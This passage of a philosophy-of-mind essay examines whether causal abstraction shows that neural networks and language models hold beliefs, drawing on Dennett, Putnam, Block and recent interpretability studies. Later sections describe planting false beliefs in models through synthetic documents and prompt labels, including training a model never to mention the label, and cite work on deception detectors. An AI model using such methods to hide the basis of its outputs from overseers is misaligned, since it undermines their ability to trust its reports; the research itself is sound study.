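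Dennett sometimes replies that when a prediction fails, we look for missing information or unusual goals before we question someone's rationality, and that in extreme cases we give up the intentional stance. Stich answers that nobody first supposes that the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to steal two cents. We do look for hidden motives when a mistake is hard to imagine making ourselves. For example, suppose Otto has learned to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. We would not accept it as an excuse if he said that he saw the light and remembered the rule, but that it never occurred to him to order one.

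Stich also doubts that evolution would make us rational. An animal that falls ill after a meal may do well to avoid all similar foods, even if most of them are safe.

I think Stich is right about ideal rationality, but a causal model of beliefs and desires doesn't need it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require A to be the rational thing to do. We could write an equation in which the boy gives the wrong change one time in ten. But if the equations can include any pattern of behaviour, it is no longer clear what makes some of it a mistake.

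Geiger and colleagues raise this problem for neural networks. Suppose a network judges whether two faces have the same expression, and it wrongly answers "same" for one pair. We would like to say that it misrepresents those faces. But we could also write a slightly different high-level model, with a variable that is 1 for every pair with matching expressions and for this pair too. This model fits the network perfectly, and under it the network has made no mistake. So to say that the network misrepresents the faces, we have to prefer the less accurate abstraction. Similarly, the boy might be subtracting badly or flawlessly following a rule that gives 23 where subtraction gives 25.

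Dennett describes a related case in which two people agree about everything a machine will ever do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which program the machine is really running has no answer.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer the less accurate model because it is simpler, and so predicts better in general, or because the system tends to correct the outputs that the model treats as errors. We can test for correction by asking the boy to count again. If he finds the missing two cents, he was probably trying to subtract, since the odd rule would give 23 again. A model that included his recounting could then be accurate and still treat the first answer as a slip. But if a system never corrects an output, and nothing we do would make it do so, Dennett's view that there is no answer seems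 more plausible.

### Rocks and walls

Some philosophers have argued that there are far too many rival mappings, not just the few fairly sensible ones discussed so far. In 1988 Putnam claimed that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. In 1992 Searle made the similar claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, notes that these claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

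Putnam's argument, in rough form, starts from the fact that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since it is always warming, cooling or losing atoms. Suppose that over three minutes Jim wants coffee but thinks there is none, then learns that there is some, then goes to the kitchen. Call the rock's states during those minutes r1, r2 and r3. If we map these to Jim's states in order, the rock goes through the same sequence as Jim. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, an online essay, points out that we could replace the rock with whole numbers, matching one to each step of a computation, but the map would then just be a list of the steps.

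Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. His account uses automata whose states have several components. A physical system implements such an automaton only if it has a part for each component and the parts affect one another as the automaton's rules require.

To implement the coffee model, the rock would need separate parts for B and D, and it would have to give the right result for all four combinations of their values. In r2, the rock supposedly both wants coffee and believes there is some. If we changed the part for B so that the rock no longer had the belief, the rock would have to end up in a state that counts as staying in a chair, and we have no reason to expect that it would.

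*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. This may matter if we want to know whether running a program could make a computer conscious, because it is hard to see how events that never happen could affect what anyone feels. But we want to know whether changing Jim's mind would keep him in his chair, and we can't learn that from a trace.

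Chalmers's conditions rule out the mappings for rocks, but not rivals like the mismatch reading. Shagrir argues that one system can meet the conditions for several automata at once. If what someone thinks depends on which automaton they implement, we would still have to say which of these automata determines their thoughts.

### Every algorithm in one network

The freedom to translate variables before grouping them makes the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we permit every reversible translation, a neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

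1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with finite strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would produce that output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm, and each layer has at least one unit to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

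These are fairly weak assumptions, although Sutter and colleagues say that the second and third can fail in some settings. The result is less general than Putnam's. The algorithm has to solve the same task as the network, so a network that adds numbers doesn't implement a chess program. The result also covers only interventions that transplant values from one input to another, as in the interchange abstraction that researchers often use.

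To see roughly why this is true, suppose a network solves the coffee task in a way that has nothing to do with beliefs. Each input has its own pattern of activations, so we can work out what B should be from the pattern. We then choose a translation that gives this value its own coordinate and stores everything else in the other coordinates.

Now we transplant the value of B from one input into another. If no real input produces the resulting combination, the translation can send it to any unused activations, so we choose ones that lead to the action the coffee model predicts. We do the same for every other such combination. Like the map from the rock, this translation is really a long list of answers, but it also gives the right results under intervention.

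To find out whether such translations can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to perform them. They then transplanted values and measured how often the result matched the algorithm's prediction. One task was to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

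They also tested language models from a family called Pythia. A sentence introduced two people and described one giving something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The two smallest models never learned to do this, and models with random weights can't. But with a non-linear translation, even the models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex translation worked almost perfectly before and after that.

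Models that can't do the task don't meet the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain this result. The most likely explanation is that the translation learned to do the task itself. If so, a high score measures what the network and the translation can do together, and may not be evidence about the network alone.

The translations did not always work. For one algorithm, which copies the first object before working out the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is about what guessing would achieve on a task with two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation network was too small. A translation that exists in principle may therefore be very hard to find. A translation trained on sentences with one set of names also did badly on sentences with different names, so a translation that works on familiar inputs may not work on new ones.

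### A speaker with a list

A speaker, like a translation, could perhaps be a list of answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet process information so differently that only one of them is intelligent. His best-known example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length, such as an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and types the next line. If people could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would need replies for 10^60 different conversations, so nobody could build it.

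Suppose the stored conversations are ones that Jim might have had. Jane can then predict what the machine will type by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. If she tells it that the pot is empty, it will stop recommending the kitchen. Dennett would probably accept these ascriptions. Stich describes two robots that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions. Ascribing the same beliefs and desires to all three predicts their actions equally well. Block's machine is an extreme version of Sally.

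The belief is harder to find inside the machine, because no single part of the list of stored replies is the belief. Changing one reply changes only what the machine says at one point in one conversation. To make it consistently deny that there was coffee, we would have to change an enormous number of replies.

But the machine also has to keep its place in the list, and its place depends on the conversation so far. We could define B as 1 if, after the same conversation, Jim would believe that there was coffee. To set B to 0, we would move the machine to the place it would have reached if someone had also told it that the pot was empty. All its later answers about coffee would then change together.

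So intentional prediction can succeed even if no separate part of a system is a belief. If we permit any mapping, we can probably still find a belief variable B in such a system. But working out B from the conversation requires understanding the conversation, and that processing happens in the mapping rather than in the machine.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that we can tell from the machine's linguistic behaviour, not from its internal processes, that it isn't intelligent. A machine with an hour of stored conversation runs out of replies after an hour, but a longer list would delay this for as long as we liked. So I doubt that the time limit is what makes the machine seem unintelligent.

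### Which maps should count?

The obvious solution is to permit only some maps, and researchers most often permit only linear ones, such as rotations. One reason is that the rest of a network can easily use information stored linearly. Another is that in the 2025 experiments, the accuracy of linear maps roughly tracked how well the language model did the task, while complex maps were accurate however well the model did.

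This restriction rules out the strange translations in the theorem. It also rules out the mismatch reading if the cue and the need each have their own unit, because no weighted sum of the two units gives V. But if each of the four states had its own unit, which was on only in that state, V would be the sum of two units, just as B is, and we could not use the restriction to choose between them.

Allowing only linear maps might exclude real variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in a sequence. No linear map can separate the two. They know of no such variable in a large pretrained language model, so this exclusion may not matter much.

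It is more worrying that linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example about grammar. Imagine a language model in which a quantity s controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We add a neuron g, which is 1 if the subject of the sentence is a woman and −1 if it is a man, and connect it to nothing. It can't affect anything the model does. Now define

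p = g + s and q = g − s.

Suppose s is 0 for both "the man" and "the woman", and the verb becomes plural when s is above 0.5. For the man, p and q are both −1. For the woman, p is 1. If we transplant her value of p into the sentence about the man and leave q alone, s becomes (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the model writes "the man are". The model appears to make verbs plural for women only because we added g to s.

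They call such variables parasite features, and found them in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also prove that pure rotations can find them under stricter assumptions. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, can add two-digit numbers. The natural hypothesis is that it carries a one, as children learn to do. If so, transplanting the supposed carry variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Transplants like this often had the predicted effect.

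But the direction that separated sums with carrying from sums without it was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When the researchers deleted both directions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model probably wasn't using this variable to add, though the deletion isn't conclusive because models can sometimes make up for missing parts.

Another proposal is to permit only maps that pick out natural properties. The presence of a cue seems more natural than a mismatch between a cue and a need, but the cue is also V XOR W, so someone who started with V and W could call the cue contrived. Geiger and colleagues point out that if we care only about manipulation and control, an unnatural map is fine. It gives us complete control of the system and lets us change one high-level variable at a time, so we would need some other reason to care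 about naturalness.

We could instead penalise complicated maps, much as Dennett's criterion penalises long lists of exceptions. This works well against the rock and Block's machine. For less extreme cases, we would have to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, and in 2025 Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to do this. Researchers never agreed on a solution to the same problem with probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations.

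A theory of representation might help us choose a map. On one theory that Geiger and colleagues discuss, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part could misrepresent the property. The gender neuron carries information that the model never uses, so by this test it doesn't represent gender. But a variable in the middle of a computation seems to get much of its content from its causal role, and we can't identify that role until we choose a map.

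A theory that relies on the system's history, as Dretske's does, could avoid this circle. We would then need to know how the animal learned as well as how it works now.

Geiger and colleagues put the most weight on generalisation. They think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using a general algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would perform on new versions of a task. The translation that failed on new names shows that this test can also expose a bad map.

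However, the new cases have to differ enough from the old ones. The parasite features also worked on examples the researchers had held back from training, because those were of the same kind as the training examples. No number of new cases can separate the belief reading from the mismatch reading if the animal still has the same four states and acts on them in the same way.

Suppose an illness makes the animal permanently hungry. In the belief reading, we replace the equation for D with D = 1 and keep the equation for B. In the mismatch reading, we have to replace the equations for both V and W. The belief reading therefore makes it easier to predict how the illness would affect the animal.

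Brown and Jones could try the same test on Ella. If her circumstances changed and Brown had to revise one belief while Jones had to revise twenty, we would have good reason to prefer Brown's interpretation. Dennett could still reply that Brown had found a more useful pattern rather than a deeper fact about what Ella believes.

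## Tests on neural networks and language models

Researchers can set any unit in an artificial neural network to any value and see how the output changes. No surgeon can do this with three of Jim's neurons to see whether he walks to the kitchen. Researchers can also read every unit and run the same input again as often as they like. But they still have to work out which units to change and how, because training doesn't label any pattern of activity as a belief.

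### Copying a state between two runs

The usual solution is to take the values from the network itself. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another, then check whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

Take the task of judging whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Let L be 1 if the first two objects are the same, and let R be 1 if the last two are the same. The hypothesis is that the network works out L and R separately and answers "yes" when L = R. To test whether certain units hold L, we can do the following:

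1. Run the network on a base input, such as (A, A, B, B). L and R are both 1, so the answer should be yes.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (C, D, E, F), and record the units that supposedly hold L. L and R are both 0, so the answer should again be yes.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those units with the recorded values and let the rest of the network carry on from there.
4. Make the same change in the high-level model. L is now 0, from the source, and R is still 1, from the base, so the model predicts no.
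5. Compare this prediction with the network's answer.

Neither ordinary run gave "no", so a network that gives "no" after the intervention can't just be repeating the source's answer. Researchers repeat this test for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the high-level model's, which they call the interchange intervention accuracy. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

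Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network that did the task perfectly, even with objects it had never seen. Others had argued that only a system with something like symbols could generalise in this way. This is the network in which L and R appeared only after a rotation. When the researchers searched for the two variables in groups of unrotated units, the best groups scored only 60%, and another way of choosing units scored 73%.

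A computer searched for the right rotation by carrying out interchange interventions on the rotated coordinates and adjusting the rotation to make the network's answers agree better with the high-level model. The network's weights stayed fixed. With the best rotation, accuracy reached 100% in the first layer but stayed at about 50% in the third, presumably because the network had already combined L and R into an answer by then.

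A search like this might find L and R in any network, so the researchers also ran it on networks with random weights, which could only guess at the task. It achieved nothing on small ones, but accuracy began to rise once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A perfect score is therefore better evidence in a small network than in a huge one. (With arbitrary reversible maps instead of rotations, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes a perfect score cheaper still.)

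The researchers also tested whether L was a single variable, since the network might have stored the first two objects separately and compared them later. They tried to identify the first object from the part of the network that held L, and did no better than chance. The network seems to have stored whether the two objects were the same without storing what they were.

The same check had the opposite result for BERT, an early language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. A high-level model scored 100% with one variable for whether the sentences contain a "not" and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". But the second variable split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so BERT had stored the words themselves rather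 than the fact that one implies the other.

A state might pass every interchange test for the belief that there is coffee in the kitchen without encoding that belief. It might contain only "coffee" and "kitchen", which a later part of the network combines.

### States that the network never enters

Copying only part of a state from one run into another can create a state the network would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the values of two units always lie within a distance of 1 from the point (0, 0). One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If we copy the first unit from the first run into the second, we get (1, 1), which is outside this range because it is about 1.41 away from (0, 0). They prove that enough copying leads outside the natural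 range for almost any shape that range could have. They also found unnatural states when they tested three popular methods, including the search for rotations, on real networks.

This is often harmless. If the next layer's output does not depend on the direction in which the state has deviated, the rest of the network behaves as it would have without the deviation.

Intervening on a network's state can also mislead. Grant and colleagues describe a small circuit with three units, which classifies an input as type A if any of them fires. Natural inputs of type A switch on either the first unit or the second, and inputs of type B switch on none. Researchers often try to change what a network represents by adding to its state the average difference between the states that two types of input produce. When Grant and colleagues did this with one of the type B inputs, the circuit classified it as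 type A, as intended, but only the third unit fired, and no natural input ever switches that unit on. The output therefore didn't show that the intervention had recreated the state that natural type A inputs produce. Similarly, if a surgeon tried to give Jim a belief and he then walked to the kitchen, the walk alone wouldn't show that he had the belief, because the surgeon might have stimulated a nerve in his leg by mistake.

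An edit can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test their interventions in several and report how far the resulting states are from natural ones. As a partial remedy, they suggest penalising the search for a rotation whenever it produces a state far from the natural ones with the same high-level values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made the altered states more natural without reducing accuracy. But they warn that hidden pathways like the third unit may remain.

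If a belief and a desire never occur together in ordinary life, researchers using causal abstraction can test what the coffee model predicts for that combination only by putting the system in an unnatural state. They then can't be sure that the result is evidence of how the system normally works.

### What Carla believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interchange interventions to study how a language model tracks the beliefs of characters in stories. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model, Llama 3 70B, should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes her container holds, but "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it holds, because neither character can see what the other does.

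They hypothesized that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. When the question arrives, the model uses the labels for the character and the container to find the label of the right drink, in this case "second drink". It then uses that label to find the word "coffee".

To test this, they wrote a second version of each story, with the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks. The right answer was now "tea", which was the first drink. They copied the model's state at the last word of the prompt from the second story into the first. When they copied it from a late layer, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 stories. When they copied it from certain earlier layers, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The hypothesis predicts this answer, because the copied state would mean "first drink" and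 the first drink in the original story was beer.

Prakash and colleagues then added a sentence saying that one character could observe the other. Copying the model's state from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't should change the answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying the state at the added sentence did this in layers 10 to 23, while copying the state at the question did it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were copied together. To explain this, they propose that the model keeps two copies of a reference, one at each place, and has to match them to retrieve the information. Anyone who had changed only one copy in those layers might have wrongly concluded that it played no part in the answer.

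So the language model has something like Jane's model of Jim. It represents what Carla believes, but that doesn't mean it shares her belief, just as a novelist doesn't believe everything her characters do. A character's beliefs can also differ from the facts of the story. For example, the model can output that Bob doesn't know what is in Carla's container, even though the container holds coffee in the story.

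It is also unclear how much of the mechanism is specific to beliefs, because other researchers have found similar order labels in models that only had to track ordinary objects. The main tests used short stories with two characters, and only those where the model already answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes.

### Sixteen answers and one number

We could start to find out whether a language model has beliefs of its own by taking the intentional stance and asking whether beliefs predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with nine models on three kinds of problem. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

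There were 500 cases of each kind, and Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 different outputs on every case. One was a probability, and two were multiple-choice judgements of how likely something was. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. In 12 of these, the prompt specified the stakes in one of three ways, which should all lead to the same choice. For example, a model might have to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%. Or it might have to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test. Or it might have to accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. If p is the chance of disease, the bet pays on average when

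4p − (1 − p) > 0,

which is true when p is above 0.2.

The hypothesis was that a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs. The stated probability should be z on average, with some noise. For a yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of yes = α + β · (log-odds of z),

where β is positive, so that a higher z always makes yes more likely. The values of α and β can differ between decisions. If β is 2 and the decision tips at z = 0.2, the model should say yes about 75% of the time when z is 0.3 and about 16% of the time when z is 0.1.

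These restrictions are important because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, one number could encode any behaviour if the rule connecting it to the outputs were complicated enough.

The researchers fitted the rules on some of the cases. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, such as which of two patients the model is more likely to screen. Guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on all three kinds of problem, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

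Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the predictions transferred. They fitted the rules on two ways of describing the stakes and tested them on the third, did the same with three kinds of problem, and also changed both at once. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models but got significantly worse for weaker ones.

Adding a second number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference to the predictions. The second number might have captured a tendency that varied separately from the belief, such as extra caution with elderly patients. The probabilities that the best models stated when asked gave over 90% of the predictive performance, so for these models it was hardly necessary to infer z from many answers.

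This is strong evidence that belief is a real pattern in the behaviour of these models, because one number replaces 16 answers and works for questions not used to fit the rules.

But it doesn't show that anything inside a model corresponds to z. The model gave each of the 16 answers in a separate run, so no single internal state produced them all. Imagine that 16 doctors who trained from the same textbook each read a patient's file and answer one question about the patient. A single number, the patient's risk according to the textbook, would predict all their answers because they used the same file and textbook, even though they share no brain state. Each run of a language model may produce a similar internal state that determines the answer, but we would have to look inside the model and intervene to find out. Smolin and Wilder say that they evaluate beliefs in purely predictive terms, and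 that a sceptic could accept all their results.

One of their experiments comes closer to an intervention. They had two of the models reason about a patient's case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked several times for a probability. About half the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The patient's file was the same every time, so the reasoning must have affected the answer. This also means that a belief may belong less to a language model in general than to the model in a particular conversation.

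### When the goals are unknown too

Smolin and Wilder made their task easier by stating the goal in most of the prompts, whereas usually we aren't told what a language model is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can be fairly sure about animals' desires, such as hunger, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. It is unclear what desires language models have, if any, so their behaviour is consistent with many different beliefs.

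Even a stated goal doesn't fully solve this problem. Some of the weaker models required a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. If such a model puts the risk at 25% but declines a bet that is worth taking when the risk is above 20%, it might have a lower degree of belief than it stated, be averse to betting, or be bad at following instructions. The strongest models showed very little difference between the two kinds of decision.

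### Knowing about the wall

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside the model gpt-oss-20b and tested whether its actions matched them. The model moved around a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 200 attempts, with a total of 3,194 decisions.

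They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its activations. To estimate its desires, they looked for the values of the different states of the grid that would best explain the moves it made. The belief-action gap is then

expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made,

where both expectations use the beliefs from the probes.

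For instance, suppose the probes assign a 70% probability to the model being in square 1 and 30% to it being in square 2. Moving right leads to a state worth 3 from square 1 and 0 from square 2, so its expected value is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1. Moving up leads to a state worth 1 from square 1 and 2 from square 2, so its expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. If the model moves up, the gap is 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8.

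The model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better after it had reasoned. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced it to move without reasoning, and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the estimated beliefs became vaguer. On states that the probes had not trained on, they identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. This suggests that the better fit did not come from a more accurate idea of where the model was.

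I would be cautious about the size of this drop, because the researchers estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning and measured each gap against its own estimate. The first set of values predicted only 29.2% of the moves in new states, where guessing among four moves would give 25%. The second set predicted 45.2%. Here too, nobody knows the agent's goals, and some of the improvement may be in the estimates rather than in the model.

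Other observations don't depend on those estimates. In three cases, the model correctly answered that there was a wall in a certain direction but moved that way anyway. The researchers also interrupted its reasoning at many points to check which move it preferred and to ask about its situation. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers about its current situation changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. If its beliefs were driving its choices, we might expect the two to change together more often, although this count would miss changes in confidence.

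Okcu and colleagues then intervened, first on the text of the reasoning and then on the activations. They took the prompt from one decision and attached reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. When they made the model answer at once, it gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made for that prompt. They also tried adding a single sentence that called the second-best move correct. This always changed the model's preference when it had given its top move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more.

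Changing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations at roughly the last dozen words of the model's reasoning because a probe there could measure fairly well how settled the model's choice was. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended move.

| Edit to the activations | Produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| Push the state in a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
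| Push it equally far in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the state with one from another decision | 0% |
| Replace the whole state at those words, in the best layer | 20.8% |

The model's internal states do affect what it does, since the transplanted text can only have worked by changing them. Okcu and colleagues say that their results don't show that the information goes unused. Editing the last dozen words may have had little effect because the model could still read all its earlier reasoning when it answered, and that reasoning may have held other copies of the same information, as happened with the sentence about who could see whom. The probe also read how settled the choice was, not which move the model was about to choose.

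The transplanted text did not isolate a belief either. A page of someone else's reasoning can change the model's beliefs about where it is and which move is best, as well as its immediate goal. The added sentence told the model what to do. Like Jane's message about the kitchen, these interventions are fat-handed.

### Changing one fact

A more direct way to intervene on a standing belief is to change what a model has learned. If the change alters a belief, it should also alter whatever follows from that belief, and nothing else. *RippleEdits*, a widely used set of test questions, checks both. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to name a different person as the sibling of the musician Prince. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should now give the new person's profession, but its answers to unrelated questions about Prince should stay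 the same.

Editing a fact in a language model can change too little or too much. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, after successful edits, two models correctly answered only 33% and 50% of questions about logical consequences, although these figures come from just nine and eight edits. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes how an edit can also change facts that seem unrelated to the edited one but lie close to it in the model's internal representations. Ramsey and colleagues expected this kind of failure of separability from distributed memory.

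*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to give Llama 3.3 70B a false belief. The first stated the claim persuasively in the prompt. The second adjusted the weights that seem to store the fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all written as if the claim were true.

One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking about cakes directly, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Adjusting particular weights worked badly on tests like these because it often changed one aspect of the fact without changing the rest. The persuasive prompt and the invented documents both worked well, except that the model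 was less likely to act on blatantly false facts in practical tasks. When another model argued with it, or when it was instructed to rely on common sense, the model often abandoned the belief from the prompt but usually kept the belief from the documents.

The most narrowly targeted method gave the worst results, and the one that changed the most about the model gave the best. This is some evidence against the idea that a belief is stored in one small group of weights, but such a group may still exist, because the targeted method may have changed the wrong weights. The researchers generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications. The model may therefore have learned some of the consequences directly instead of inferring them, which makes the success of the documents less impressive.

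*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) largely avoids this problem. Sutradhar and Roger trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a label that stated the fact. They then put a new false fact in the label, which the model had seen no documents about. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the label 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training. Although the model could not have learned the consequences of these new facts from documents, it used the facts to explain what would follow and to make rough estimates, often nearly as reliably as a model trained on the particular fact.

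This is quite close to setting a single variable, because researchers can change the label without changing any weights. They also used a method that translates a network's intermediate states into words, and found that words like "false" rarely came up when the trained model used a false fact from the label, but came up much more often in the original model.

However, the new belief was weaker than one learned from documents about that fact, and the model gave it up more easily when a user objected. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for never mentioning the label, which raised its scores on some tests. They acknowledge that this makes the scores harder to trust, because a model could learn not to mention the label without holding the new belief.

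Even beliefs learned from documents do not always have uniform effects. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it a text that stated the same law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false. As with Jim's pattern (0, 1, 1), a single yes-or-no variable for the belief would predict some of the behavior incorrectly.
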